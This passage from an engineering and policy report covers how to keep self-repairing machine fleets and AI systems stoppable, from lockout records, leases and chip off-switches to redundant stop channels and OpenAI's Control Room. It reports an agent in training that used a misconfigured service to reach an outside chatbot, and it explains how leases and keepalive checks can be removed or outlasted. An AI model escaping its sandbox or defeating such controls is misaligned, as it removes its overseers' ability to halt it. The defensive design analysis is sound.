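A stop record can also fail by expiring too soon. Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of data on several computers, can't delete something just by erasing it, because a computer that was disconnected at the time would return with its old copy and the others would copy it back. Cassandra therefore writes a deletion marker, called a tombstone. By default, it may discard the marker after ten days, and Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* warns that a computer disconnected for longer can still bring the data back. A stop record likewise has to outlast the longest time a repairer could be out of contact. The simplest rule is to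 keep it until someone signs a release.

People forget to lift stops, and a healthy machine can then stay off for months. The lockout rule requires someone other than the person using the procedures to inspect them at least once a year. A fleet with many stop records would probably need someone to review them every week.

### Stopping the repairers before the workers

Operators depend less on records if they switch off the repairers first. With no repairers running, the repair ratio *r* is zero, and every machine the operators switch off stays off, no matter how slowly they work.

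Suppose operators take 10 minutes on average to disable one of the solar farm's robots, and a repairer takes five minutes on average to switch one back on, with the same random timing as in the earlier model. If operators begin with the two repairers, disabling the first takes 10 minutes. Getting both off takes another 30 minutes, because the second can switch the first back on. The eight cleaners then take 80 minutes, so the whole fleet is off in two hours on average.

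Starting with the cleaners takes far longer. The first takes 10 minutes to turn off and the second takes 30. After that, both repairers are busy, and together they restore robots four times as fast as operators disable them. Each additional cleaner takes 10 minutes plus four times as long as the one before, so the third takes 130 minutes, the fourth 530, and the eighth more than 94 days. On average, it takes 126 days to get all eight cleaners off at once, and both repairers are still running then.

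Before a crew touches a power line, electricity companies already disable any reclosers, which are switches that automatically turn the power back on after a fault. According to the *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* from OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, the control-room operator disconnects every source of power to the line, then disables and tags the reclosers and takes remote-controlled switches off remote control. Field workers then test that the line is dead and connect it to the ground. Remote control has to be disabled, not just left unused, because OSHA notes that stray radio waves have been known to operate such switches.

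Engineers at AWS also had to switch off automatic failover during the 2025 outage. Unreliable health checks were triggering failover and repeatedly taking working equipment out of service, then putting it back. Disabling failover at 9:36 a.m. let all the healthy equipment return, and the engineers turned failover on again at 2:09 p.m.

For those four and a half hours, the system was less protected against real failures. Operators of a cooling system might not be able to accept that risk, and may have to leave some repairers on and rely on records to control them.

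This approach also fails if operators overlook a repairer, which is easy to do when one program restores a setting that another enforces. And if every machine can repair every other, there are no separate repairers to stop first. The designer then has to give each machine a separate switch for repair, so that operators can turn repair off before they stop the machine's other work. A robot halfway through a job also needs time to put down what it is carrying, or it could leave a battery hanging above someone.

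### Leases that people have to renew

A lease that expires unless a person renews it can stop a machine that no command can reach. Suppose each robot has a 24-hour lease, and a person resets it to the full 24 hours every 8 hours. A robot that loses contact can keep running for 16 to 24 hours, depending on how recently its lease was renewed. If contact is equally likely to fail at any moment, the average is 20 hours.

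After a successful renewal, the next three are due at hours 8, 16 and 24. A robot can miss two in a row, but missing the third as well causes an unwanted stop. The third is due exactly when the lease runs out, so in practice a designer would make the lease slightly longer to allow for a late message.

If each renewal had an independent 1% chance of failing, three in a row would fail about once in a million attempts. Ten robots need 10,950 renewals a year, so the fleet would have an unwanted stop about once every 90 years. But renewals are likely to fail together. If the equipment that sends renewals breaks, no robot stops for the first 16 hours, but the whole fleet has stopped by hour 24.

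Renewing a 24-hour lease every hour would let a robot miss 23 renewals in a row, but the robot could still run for up to 24 hours out of contact. Only a shorter lease reduces that time. With a one-hour lease, an unreachable robot stops within an hour, but a radio outage of that length also stops the entire fleet.

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, can run on permissions that expire much sooner. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop that allows motor power only while every registered controller keeps checking in on time. *Keepalive Service* allows a more gradual response. In its example, a robot that receives no check-in records the event after 10 seconds, begins returning after 15, cuts power to its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. According to the company's *release notes*, the Keepalive service is out of beta testing and in use on Spot.

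However, a controlling program can remove a keepalive policy at any time, and Spot has been able to operate without either service since version 3.3 of its software. These checks are a sensible precaution against lost contact, but they wouldn't stop a program that had permission to remove them.

Leases can also make recovery harder. AWS uses leases to keep track of its physical servers, and these gradually timed out during the outage. When the database they depended on came back at 2:25 in the morning, the management system had so many leases to re-establish that the attempts timed out before it could finish. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they didn't have all the leases back until 5:28. Programs that were already running weren't affected because these leases controlled only new launches and other changes, but a lease on permission to run would have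 stopped them when it expired.

Repair software may also treat an expired permission as a fault. During the same outage, some machines in Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't refresh their credentials. When the credentials expired, the automation tried to replace the machines. A robot fleet that worked this way would start a new robot whenever a lease expired, so an expired lease should create a stop record too.

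Who renews the lease matters as well. Staff who have to approve ten renewals three times a day will be tempted to write a script that does it for them. A renewed lease then shows only that the script is running, and operators who want to stop the robots must find the script and turn it off.

### Off-switches inside AI chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building leases into the chips that run AI models. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control something the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would work as follows:

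1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key, which it keeps somewhere else.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip no longer computes correctly.

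The random number is different every time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Petrie chose expiring permission over a stop command because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

The design would also frustrate a repair loop, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. If a robot switched a chip off and on again, the chip would have no permission to run, and neither would a replacement.

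But the allowance counts operations rather than hours, so an idle chip keeps its permission, and a chip running at half speed keeps it for twice as long. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work. A chip could keep running for days after the authoriser had decided to stop it. And if a power cut reset every chip in a data centre, they would all need new licences at once, which could cause the same kind of jam that AWS had with its leases.

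A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion, such as Nvidia's H100. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts this with a design that puts all enforcement in a single processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. One processor might be easier to inspect, but breaking it would defeat the lease.

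Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, and that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older ones. Even if everything worked, the blocks would stop only computation, and a robot with an ordinary processor would keep running.

### Keeping something essential out of reach

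Machines can't restart a stopped unit if they don't have something it needs. For example, under the lockout rule, a worker who unplugs a machine doesn't need to lock it off as long as she alone controls the plug. If she uses a tag where she could have used a lock, the rule requires extra protection, such as removing a valve's handle. Crews on power lines may likewise remove the handle of a switch that outsiders could reach.

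The choice of what to withhold determines how quickly it takes effect:

| What people withhold | When it takes effect | How machines might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The right to restore power | At once, for machines that are already off | Batteries, or an arm that can reach the breaker |
| Keys for signing leases | When the current leases run out | A stolen or copied key |
| Fuel | When the tanks are empty | Deliveries that software can order |
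| Spare parts | When the stock runs out, perhaps after months | Parts from other machines |

Petrie suggests dividing control of the signing keys among several independent parties, so that a thief would have to compromise more than one. Different batches of chips could also have different keys, which would limit the damage from a theft.

Such a design usually fails because of a convenience added later. For example, somebody gives the maintenance software a purchasing account so that it can reorder filters, and the software can then use the account to reorder everything else. Designers should recheck what the machines can reach whenever somebody gives them a new tool or permission.

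Recovery also has to wait for a person. If storms trip the solar farm's main breaker six times a year and a technician takes two hours to get there, the robots lose 12 hours of charging time a year, or about 0.14%. That loss seems small for a solar farm, but a hospital could not wait two hours for backup power.

### Limiting how much the machines may restore

A limit on automatic repair lets machines fix ordinary faults but requires a person's approval before they restore a large part of the system. Kubernetes' *Configure a MachineHealthCheck* describes software that replaces failed computers in a cluster but can stop replacing them if too many have failed. In one example, the limit is 40% of 25 computers, so the software replaces the unhealthy computers if there are 10 or fewer and replaces none if there are 11 or more.

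This makes a large stop easier to maintain than a small one. If operators switch off three of the 25 computers, the software replaces all three, but it replaces none if they switch off 11 at nearly the same time. When people begin to restart the system and restore one of the 11, only 10 are missing, and the software may replace those before anybody has checked them.

Operators can mark each computer they want left off with "skip-remediation", and the repair software will skip it. They can also pause repair for the whole cluster. However, the mark is an ordinary label, not a signed record.

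Limiting the speed of repair caps the repair ratio, *r*. If the solar farm's repairers may restore a total of two robots a day, and operators can disable one every 10 minutes, or 144 a day, *r* can't exceed about 0.014, even if the repairers could work faster.

Limits on repeated attempts are common too. A recloser turns a power line back on a preset number of times and, if the fault is still there, locks itself off. Kubernetes lets operators limit how many times it retries replacing certain computers that coordinate a cluster, but if they don't set a limit, it retries forever. Even with a limit, a failure more than an hour after the previous repair doesn't count as a retry by default, so a computer that somebody switches off every two hours could come back indefinitely.

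Designers can also limit where machines restore a service. Allowing repairs only in the same building would prevent the service from moving to a site where the operator has no authority. The Xerox worm watcher similarly limited how far a worm could spread.

Limits on repair do the most harm when repair is most useful. If lightning knocks out six robots, the repairers have to wait for a person to approve the work. People who receive many such requests may also start approving them without checking them. An approval should therefore cover a stated number of machines in a stated place and then expire.

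### What is in use, and what needs the machines' cooperation

Engineers already use all five methods in some form, but mostly for simpler systems than robots that repair one another.

| Method | Established practice | Mostly a proposal | If the machines don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop records | Warning tags, Docker's "unless-stopped" | Signed records that robots and software all check | Fails |
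| Stopping repairers first | Power lines, AWS during its outage | A separate repair switch on every robot | Works if people can cut the repairers' power |
| Leases | Spot's check-ins | Off-switches embedded in AI chips | Works if separate hardware enforces them and the machines can't sign renewals |
| Withheld resources | Plugs, valve handles | Fleets designed to depend on a resource that people control | Works until the machines find another source |
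| Limits on restoration | Reclosers, Kubernetes | A limit that covers every repairer in a mixed fleet | Fails if the repairers do their own counting |

A limit can work without the repair machines' cooperation if something else enforces it. For example, a locked cabinet that releases two batteries a day would restrict repairs even if the machines ignored their instructions.

### One stop, from the order to the restart

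At the solar farm, a person renews the robots' 24-hour leases at 06:00, 14:00 and 22:00. The repairers may restore two robots a day without approval, but none when more than three are stopped. Robot 10's radio failed at 09:20 while it was working in a distant corner of the site.

At 10:00 Amina, the operator on duty, learns that a software update has made the robots drive across live cables. She signs stop record 41, which covers all ten robots and any replacements, and stops the renewals. Then she halts the repairers. Robot 9 puts down the battery it is carrying and reports that it has stopped. Robot 10 doesn't answer, so Amina has to assume that one repairer is still running.

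She stops the cleaners next. They move clear of the cables, cut power to their motors, and each store a copy of record 41. A separate controller on each robot also cancels that robot's lease. Otherwise, any cleaner that robot 10 switched back on could run until its lease expired at 06:00 the next day. Robot 10 still has its own lease, so it can keep working for up to 20 hours after Amina's order.

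Luis, a technician, reaches the farm at noon. He locks off the power to the chargers, locks the store of spares and keeps both keys. He then tries to start each cleaner to check that none moves.

At 16:40, robot 10 drives back into the yard and finds robot 4 silent. Robot 10's list of stop records dates from before 10:00 and shows no stop. But its instructions forbid repairs when it can't check the central store, and robot 4 carries a copy of the newer record. Robot 10 can also see more than three stopped robots, so it would need approval for a repair anyway. It waits, and Luis presses its emergency stop.

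If robot 10 had ignored its instructions, it could have fitted its spare battery to robot 4 and pressed the power button. Robot 4's motors would still have stayed off, because robot 4 had no lease and robot 10 had no key to sign one. If robot 10 had never returned, its own lease would have run out at 06:00. But Amina couldn't have been certain that the lease had stopped it, so she would have needed to keep record 41 in force until somebody found the robot.

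By the next morning, engineers have corrected the software. Amina has formally handed record 41 to Ben, as the lockout rule requires between shifts, and gone home. Luis has found a cracked wheel on robot 6 and signed record 42 to keep the robot off.

Ben would find little help in AI law on when to restart a stopped machine. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume. The lockout rule is more practical. Before starting a machine, workers must check that it is intact and that everyone is clear, and tell the people affected.

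Ben does the same and confirms that every robot has the corrected software. He then signs a release for record 41, which allows him to issue new leases but doesn't start anything. Luis turns the chargers back on. Ben starts only robot 1 and watches it cross a row of panels without touching a cable. Then he starts the other cleaners except robot 6, which record 42 still covers.

He starts the repairers last. If he had started them first, they could have begun restarting unchecked cleaners as soon as only three were still off. Robot 9 goes back to work once the cleaners are running. Robot 10 has to wait until Luis replaces its radio and it downloads the records it missed, including the one for robot 6.

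## How can the stop command itself be made reliable?

Luis could stop robot 10 by hand because its emergency-stop button worked. A robot runs normally even when its stop button is broken, so the fault can stay hidden for years, until somebody needs the button. Engineers reduce this risk with regular tests and redundancy. Although spare parts that keep machines working make them harder to stop, spare parts in the stop system can make it more reliable.

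### From the sensor to the switch

A stop channel is the complete path a stop takes, from the person who orders it to the device that halts the machine. Sometimes a sensor takes the person's place. Suppose the owner of the two basement pumps installs a channel that stops them when solvent leaks in:

1. A sensor detects solvent, or somebody presses a button.
2. A small logic unit checks that the signal has lasted two seconds, so that a brief flicker doesn't stop the pumps.
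3. The logic unit opens a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that cuts the power to both pumps.

A leak won't stop the pumps if the sensor, the logic unit or the contactor has failed. If the sensor fails dangerously 0.4 times per million hours, the logic unit 0.1 times and the contactor 0.5 times, the whole channel fails dangerously once per million hours, or about once in 114 years. Duplicating the logic unit would prevent at most a tenth of these failures, even though it is the most complicated part.

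The person who presses the stop button is also part of the channel. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. A second button would probably not have helped. If people fail to act in time one time in ten, even a perfect button leaves a 10% chance that the machine keeps running.

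### Keeping the stop separate from the controls

Two international standards cover the design of these channels. IEC 61508 applies to safety functions that electrical and programmable systems perform, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Both emphasize making the stop channel independent of the ordinary control system, meaning that no fault in that system can also disable the stop.

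Suppose pump B's controller freezes with the motor running. If the same controller reads the stop button, pressing the button won't stop the pump. An independent channel avoids this problem because it has its own sensor, logic unit and contactor. The repair loop belongs to the ordinary control system, so it should not be able to close that contactor. Turyshev's separate safety network for an orbital data centre follows the same principle, and so does an emergency power-off that doesn't depend on the servers it stops.

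Attackers can also target safety systems, as they did in 2017 when they planted malicious software called Triton in an industrial plant's safety controllers. The logic unit should therefore have no connection through which maintenance software, or anyone who has taken over that software, could change its program. The unit can still report its condition over a one-way link.

Designers usually make machines stop when they lose power or signal. In the basement, a small current holds the contactor closed. Pressing the button interrupts that current and stops the pumps, and so does a broken wire or a dead logic unit. If the button had to send a current to open the contactor, a broken wire would disable it, and nobody would notice until they needed to stop the pumps. The Xylem drives' stop signal has this weakness.

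Some dangerous faults remain. A contactor's metal contacts can weld together, which keeps the pumps running even without the holding current. The rule also needs adapting for machines that are safe only with power, such as a motor holding up a heavy load.

### One channel or two

Let *L* be the rate at which a channel develops dangerous faults that only a test reveals, and *T* the time between tests. The channel works just after a test, and *t* hours later the chance that it has failed is about *Lt*, as long as *Lt* is small. That chance rises steadily to *LT* just before the next test, so its average is *LT*/2. This average is the channel's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when somebody needs it.

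Suppose the owner adds a second complete channel, with the two contactors in series. Current has to pass through both, so either one can stop the pumps. The stop fails only if both channels have failed. The chance of that is (*Lt*)² after *t* hours, and (*LT*)²/3 on average.

If the contactors are in parallel, current can flow through either one, so both have to open. The stop fails if either channel has failed. The probability of this is about 2*Lt* after *t* hours and averages *LT*, twice that of a single channel.

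*Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) gives an exact formula for any number of channels. It also covers a common compromise in which any two of three channels can stop the machine, and the average is about (*LT*)².

The table uses one dangerous fault per million hours and yearly tests, so *LT* is about 0.0088. For unwanted stops, the assumed rate is an average of one false stop signal per channel every ten years, and the assumed repair time is at most a day.

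| Which channels have to act | Chance that the stop fails | Average time between unwanted stops |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.0044, or 1 in 228 | 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.000026, or 1 in 39,000 | 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.0088, or 1 in 114 | About 18,000 years |
| Any two of three | 0.000077, or 1 in 13,000 | About 6,000 years |

Among the arrangements with one or two channels, the less often an arrangement fails to stop the machine, the more often it stops it unnecessarily. Letting either of two channels stop the machine doubles the opportunities for a false alarm. If both have to agree, a false stop happens only when one channel gives a false signal and the other does the same before somebody has repaired the first. The figures in thousands of years aren't realistic, because a lightning strike or a dip in the power could easily trigger several channels at once.

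IEC 61508 sorts rarely needed safety functions into four levels. Level 1 allows a chance of failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. By that measure alone, a single channel in this example reaches level 2, and an either-of-two arrangement reaches level 4. The standard also has requirements for design and software, so a low calculated chance of failure isn't enough to qualify.

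The difference matters more in a fleet. If each of 100 robots has a single channel with these figures, all 100 stop only about two times in three. If each robot has two channels and either can stop it, all 100 stop about 99.7% of the time.

### When one fault disables both channels

That 99.7% ignores common-cause failures, such as those from a batch of bad contactors or a mistake in software that both channels run. Engineers account for them using the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel too. The chance that an either-of-two stop fails is then about:

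*βLT*/2 + ((1 − *β*)*LT*)²/3

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital safety systems in nuclear plants, describes a way to estimate *β* by grading a design in eight categories. The estimate ranges from 0.3 for a design with the worst grade in every category to about 0.001 for one with the best possible grades.

| *β* | Chance that an either-of-two stop fails |
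|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000026 |
| 0.001 | 0.000030 |
| 0.01 | 0.000069 |
| 0.1 | 0.00046 |
| 0.3 | 0.0013 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the stop fails about 18 times as often as the simple formula predicts, though still almost ten times less often than a single channel. Shared faults then cause about 95% of the remaining risk, so a third channel of the same kind would barely help. A channel that works differently would help more. The solar farm pairs the stop command with a lease that the robot must keep renewing by radio. A broken radio blocks the command, but it also prevents renewal, so the robot stops when the lease expires. The lease is much slower than the command, so it can't fully replace it in an emergency.

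### What an ordinary test can miss

The formulas assume that a test finds every fault. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) separates faults that a scheduled test can find from those that appear only when somebody really needs the stop. For example, a contactor might open during a test with the pumps idle but weld shut when it has to interrupt their full current.

Suppose yearly tests find 90% of a single channel's dangerous faults, and ten years pass without a real emergency or an overhaul. The other 10% accumulate for the whole decade. They nearly double the average chance of failure over those years, from 0.0044 if the tests found every fault to about 0.0083.

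More frequent tests help only with the faults they can detect. Operators often use partial tests, such as sending a stop signal to the logic unit without opening the contactor, because these don't interrupt work. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calculates their effect by separating the faults that partial tests detect from those that only full tests detect. If monthly partial tests find half the faults and yearly full tests find the rest, the single channel's chance of failure falls from 0.0044 to about 0.0024. Running the partial test every minute would still leave it at about 0.0022.

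The status on an operator's screen may also be wrong. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) defines two versions of the probability of failure on demand for a nuclear plant's protection system. One counts a failure from when it happens, and the other only from when somebody detects it. If a stop channel breaks the day after its yearly test, the system is without that channel for 364 days while the screen shows it as healthy.

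A test of a two-channel system can also miss a fault. If one contactor has welded shut, pressing the button still stops the pumps because the other contactor opens. The system can therefore pass its test every year with only one working channel. At the same fault rate, there is about a 16% chance that at least one of the two channels has failed after ten years. To find such a fault, the tester has to check that each channel can stop the pumps by itself.

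### Testing with the repair loop running

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, advises that tests of safety systems should match real operating conditions as closely as possible. For machines that maintain one another, those conditions include the repair loop. If engineers turn the loop off before a test, they can learn whether the machines stop, but not whether the machines would stay stopped with the loop running.

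Some repair loops are built into the software that runs large computing jobs. The chip company NVIDIA describes a recovery engine that runs in the background of large AI training jobs and detects, isolates and fixes whatever disrupts them. A data centre that uses such software should leave it on while somebody orders a training job to stop, then check that the job stays stopped until the slowest repair loop and any scheduled upgrades have had time to restart it.

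Tests should also include difficult conditions, because a fleet that stops perfectly on a quiet afternoon may not stop when the network is busy, half the robots are out of radio range and the person on duty has never used the procedure. Testing every condition on the whole fleet at once could be dangerous or very expensive, so engineers can start with one machine and a physical safeguard, then move to larger groups. They still need to test the entire fleet occasionally, because neighbouring groups might restart each other.

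A separate test should simulate a missed command. Engineers can leave one robot running on purpose and check whether it restores the others before a person reaches it. That would reveal the lone-survivor problem that the earlier models predict, without waiting for a real fault.

### When peers maintain the stop device

Machines could make one another's stop devices more reliable by repairing them, since a peer might notice a damaged button long before the yearly test. But a repairer could also disable a stop device by mistake. During a deliberate stop, a robot whose job is to keep power flowing might mistake the open contactor for a fault and replace it or bridge it with wire.

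Maintenance can itself introduce faults. To service a contactor without stopping the pumps, a robot could fit a temporary bypass around it. If the robot then left the bypass in place, the pumps would run normally, but nobody could stop them through that contactor. If a robot serviced the contactor every month and made this mistake once in 1,000 visits, it would add 0.012 dangerous faults a year, more than the 0.0088 from ordinary wear. With yearly tests, the single channel's chance of failure would more than double, from 0.0044 to about 0.010.

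A robot that services both stop channels can make the same mistake on each, and redundancy can't protect against a shared fault like that. The safest arrangement is for peers to inspect stop devices and report faults, but for people to repair them. If robots have to do the repairs, designers can limit the damage by having them service only one channel per visit. A person or an independent test device should then check that this channel can stop the machine before a robot touches the other one. A machine with a broken stop channel could also have a repair deadline, after which it stops automatically, much as the Dresden plant had 24 hours to return its locked pump to service.

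### OpenAI's central halt system

AI companies have begun building stop channels for programs as well as machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company guards against its own models during research and after release. One safeguard, Control Room, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects all the company's research jobs that produce model output, including those that train and evaluate agents or process data.

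The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

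The delay arises because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission instead of checking with Control Room every time, so each job in effect has a lease of up to 35 seconds. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero and that the stop works whether or not researchers included a stop function in their own programs.

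This design suits large groups of agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and in a group that large, at least one could easily miss a stop command. Control Room works without the agents' cooperation, because an agent can't continue without output from its model.

The system also follows the rule about lost signals. If Control Room fails, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses requests from all frontier research jobs until Control Room is working again. OpenAI is extending this protection to its other research. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt all the company's frontier research at once, which is a serious disruption but much safer than losing the ability to stop.

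The 35 seconds start only once a person or the monitoring system has decided to stop a job. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a badly configured address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job wasn't stopped until about two and a half hours after that. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a 35-second halt would hardly have shortened the incident. OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to decide in that case.

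Control Room halts a model's output, but not everything that output has already started. A program that an agent started on another computer a minute earlier could keep running. An agent that issues one command a second could also issue 35 more before the halt takes effect. The figure also excludes public services such as ChatGPT, because OpenAI shuts those down by separate methods.

The 35-second figure measures only speed. A channel that always acts within 35 seconds when it works could still fail once in 100 attempts or once in 100,000. The job also has to stay stopped. If the stop applied only to a job's identification number, recovery software might undo it by resubmitting the job under a new number, so a realistic test would leave that software running.

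### Measuring whether a fleet can be stopped

Tests alone can't easily show that a stop command is very reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, engineers would need 299 successful tests in a row. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need almost 3,000. Testing 100 robots at once gives 100 results for faults that affect robots individually, but only one result for a fault that affects them all. Engineers therefore have to combine whole-fleet tests with fault records for each part, and check the resulting reliability estimates against what happens in practice.

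The most useful measurements would be:

- the time from the first sign of danger until the last machine is in a safe state, with separate times for noticing, deciding, sending the command and halting
- the number of machines still stopped after every repair loop has had time to act
- how often each stop channel fails when tested by itself, and how often both channels of a pair fail together
- the share of known faults that the routine tests would have missed
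- the number of hours a year that each channel spends broken or bypassed
- the number of unwanted stops, since people who have to deal with too many may start bypassing the channel

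## When does stopping do harm, and who may order it?

A factory may lose an hour's production in an unwanted stop, but a patient on a ventilator could die. Some machines should therefore be hard to stop, and the people who can stop them need rules about when they are allowed to. Few such rules exist for machines that belong to several companies and repair one another.

### The case for making some machines hard to stop

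Suppose a hospital with 100 ventilators could add a channel to stop them all remotely if their software went wrong. If each ventilator received a false stop signal once in ten years, as in the pump example, the hospital would have ten unwanted stops a year. If nurses reached the patient in time in 99% of those cases, one patient would die every ten years on average. If the hospital needed the remote stop once a century, each use would have to save more than ten lives to outweigh the deaths from false stops.

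Stopping machines that handle cooling or collision avoidance can also do harm. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs its cooling pumps. A satellite that can't steer can't avoid a collision, which could scatter fragments that threaten other satellites for decades. A peer that restarts a failed pump or steering computer within seconds may prevent a disaster, and a stop that peers can't reverse removes that protection.

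Pranksters and attackers can also use a good off switch. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. He also describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Someone who could do that to a whole fleet could disable it without damaging any machines.

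But making a stop hard to use can also do harm. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

### Stopping an activity without removing every function

These are strong reasons to keep certain functions running, but they rarely justify letting a harmful activity continue. Designers can often separate the two:

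| System | What operators may need to stop | What should keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Software that changes the settings | Breathing support at settings a nurse chose |
| Data centre | The programs | Cooling and fire alarms |
| Satellite | Computing and customers' links | Steering and the command receiver |
| Freight train | Movement | Brakes |

The brakes are in the table because of an accident that Perez recounts. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town,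 derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

The same separation can limit what machines that repair one another may restore. Two cooling pumps could keep restarting each other during a shutdown, as long as neither can restart the servers. Engineers would still have to test running the pumps with the servers off, because a partial shutdown can itself be dangerous, as in Critch and Krueger's example of air traffic controllers going on strike.

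Before an emergency, operators have to separate the functions they may need to stop from those that must keep running. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Operators would face a similar choice if the same AI model steered a satellite and ran the program they wanted to stop. A simple backup program could take over the steering, though it would probably plan manoeuvres less well.

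Organisations can also prepare to manage without the machines. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going, such as patient triage or the water supply, when somebody stops an AI system. People would then have less reason to hesitate over a necessary stop.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks four questions about any stop. What means of stopping exist, and what harm might they do? Who has the authority to use them? What evidence justifies a stop? And whose knowledge counts in deciding? He compares the answers for four kinds of system:

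| System | Means | Authority | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | A button that is generally safe to press | Anyone present | A visible danger | Anyone's |
| Process plant | A fixed sequence of steps | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond set limits | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | Alarms, brakes and signals across a network | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it or act themselves | Signals that rule books define | Passengers' and staff's |
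| Agentic AI | Partial stops in several places, which the system may evade | Different companies for different parts | Mostly the company's own judgement | Developers, deployers and users each know part |

A refinery has to be shut down in sequence because cutting its power abruptly can release the heat, pressure and chemicals that the running process controls. Operators also have to interpret warning signs correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure, but staff blamed a common condensation problem. A toxic chemical was causing the pressure, and its release killed four workers.

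Workers outside the control room may recognize a danger first. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one.

Whether a train should stop when a passenger pulls the alarm depends on where the train is. On a modern train, the brakes come on if the alarm is pulled at a platform. Between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. But passengers need to know that somebody has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

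A fleet of machines that repair one another is most like the railway, because stopping one machine changes what the others do. If some machines cool or support others, the fleet may also need to be shut down in a set order, like a refinery. If the machines can recognise a stop and work around it, the fleet also has the problems of agentic AI. Perez expects real systems to combine features of several kinds.

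The fleet reverses one of the railway's main problems. Railway staff have to keep other trains from running into a stopped train, while a fleet's operators have to keep other machines from restarting a stopped one. Still, two old railway practices would suit a fleet:

- Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who ran over a detonator, a small explosive warning on the rail, had to stop. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Robot 10 at the solar farm followed a similar rule when it couldn't check the central store.
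- Later, crews could clip a wire across both rails, which made the signalling system register that stretch of track as occupied. The signals then changed to danger without anyone having to decide. A lock on a robot could similarly notify every repairer as soon as a technician closed it.

### How often do people stop harmful AI systems?

Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop rules for classifying them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

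In 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32.

In 632 of the 972 cases, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the technology or legal authority for it, and in the other 340 nobody used the stop they had, so the 80% isn't a failure rate for stop commands. The study didn't count a withdrawal after the harm was over as a stop. For example, it recorded no stop when a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

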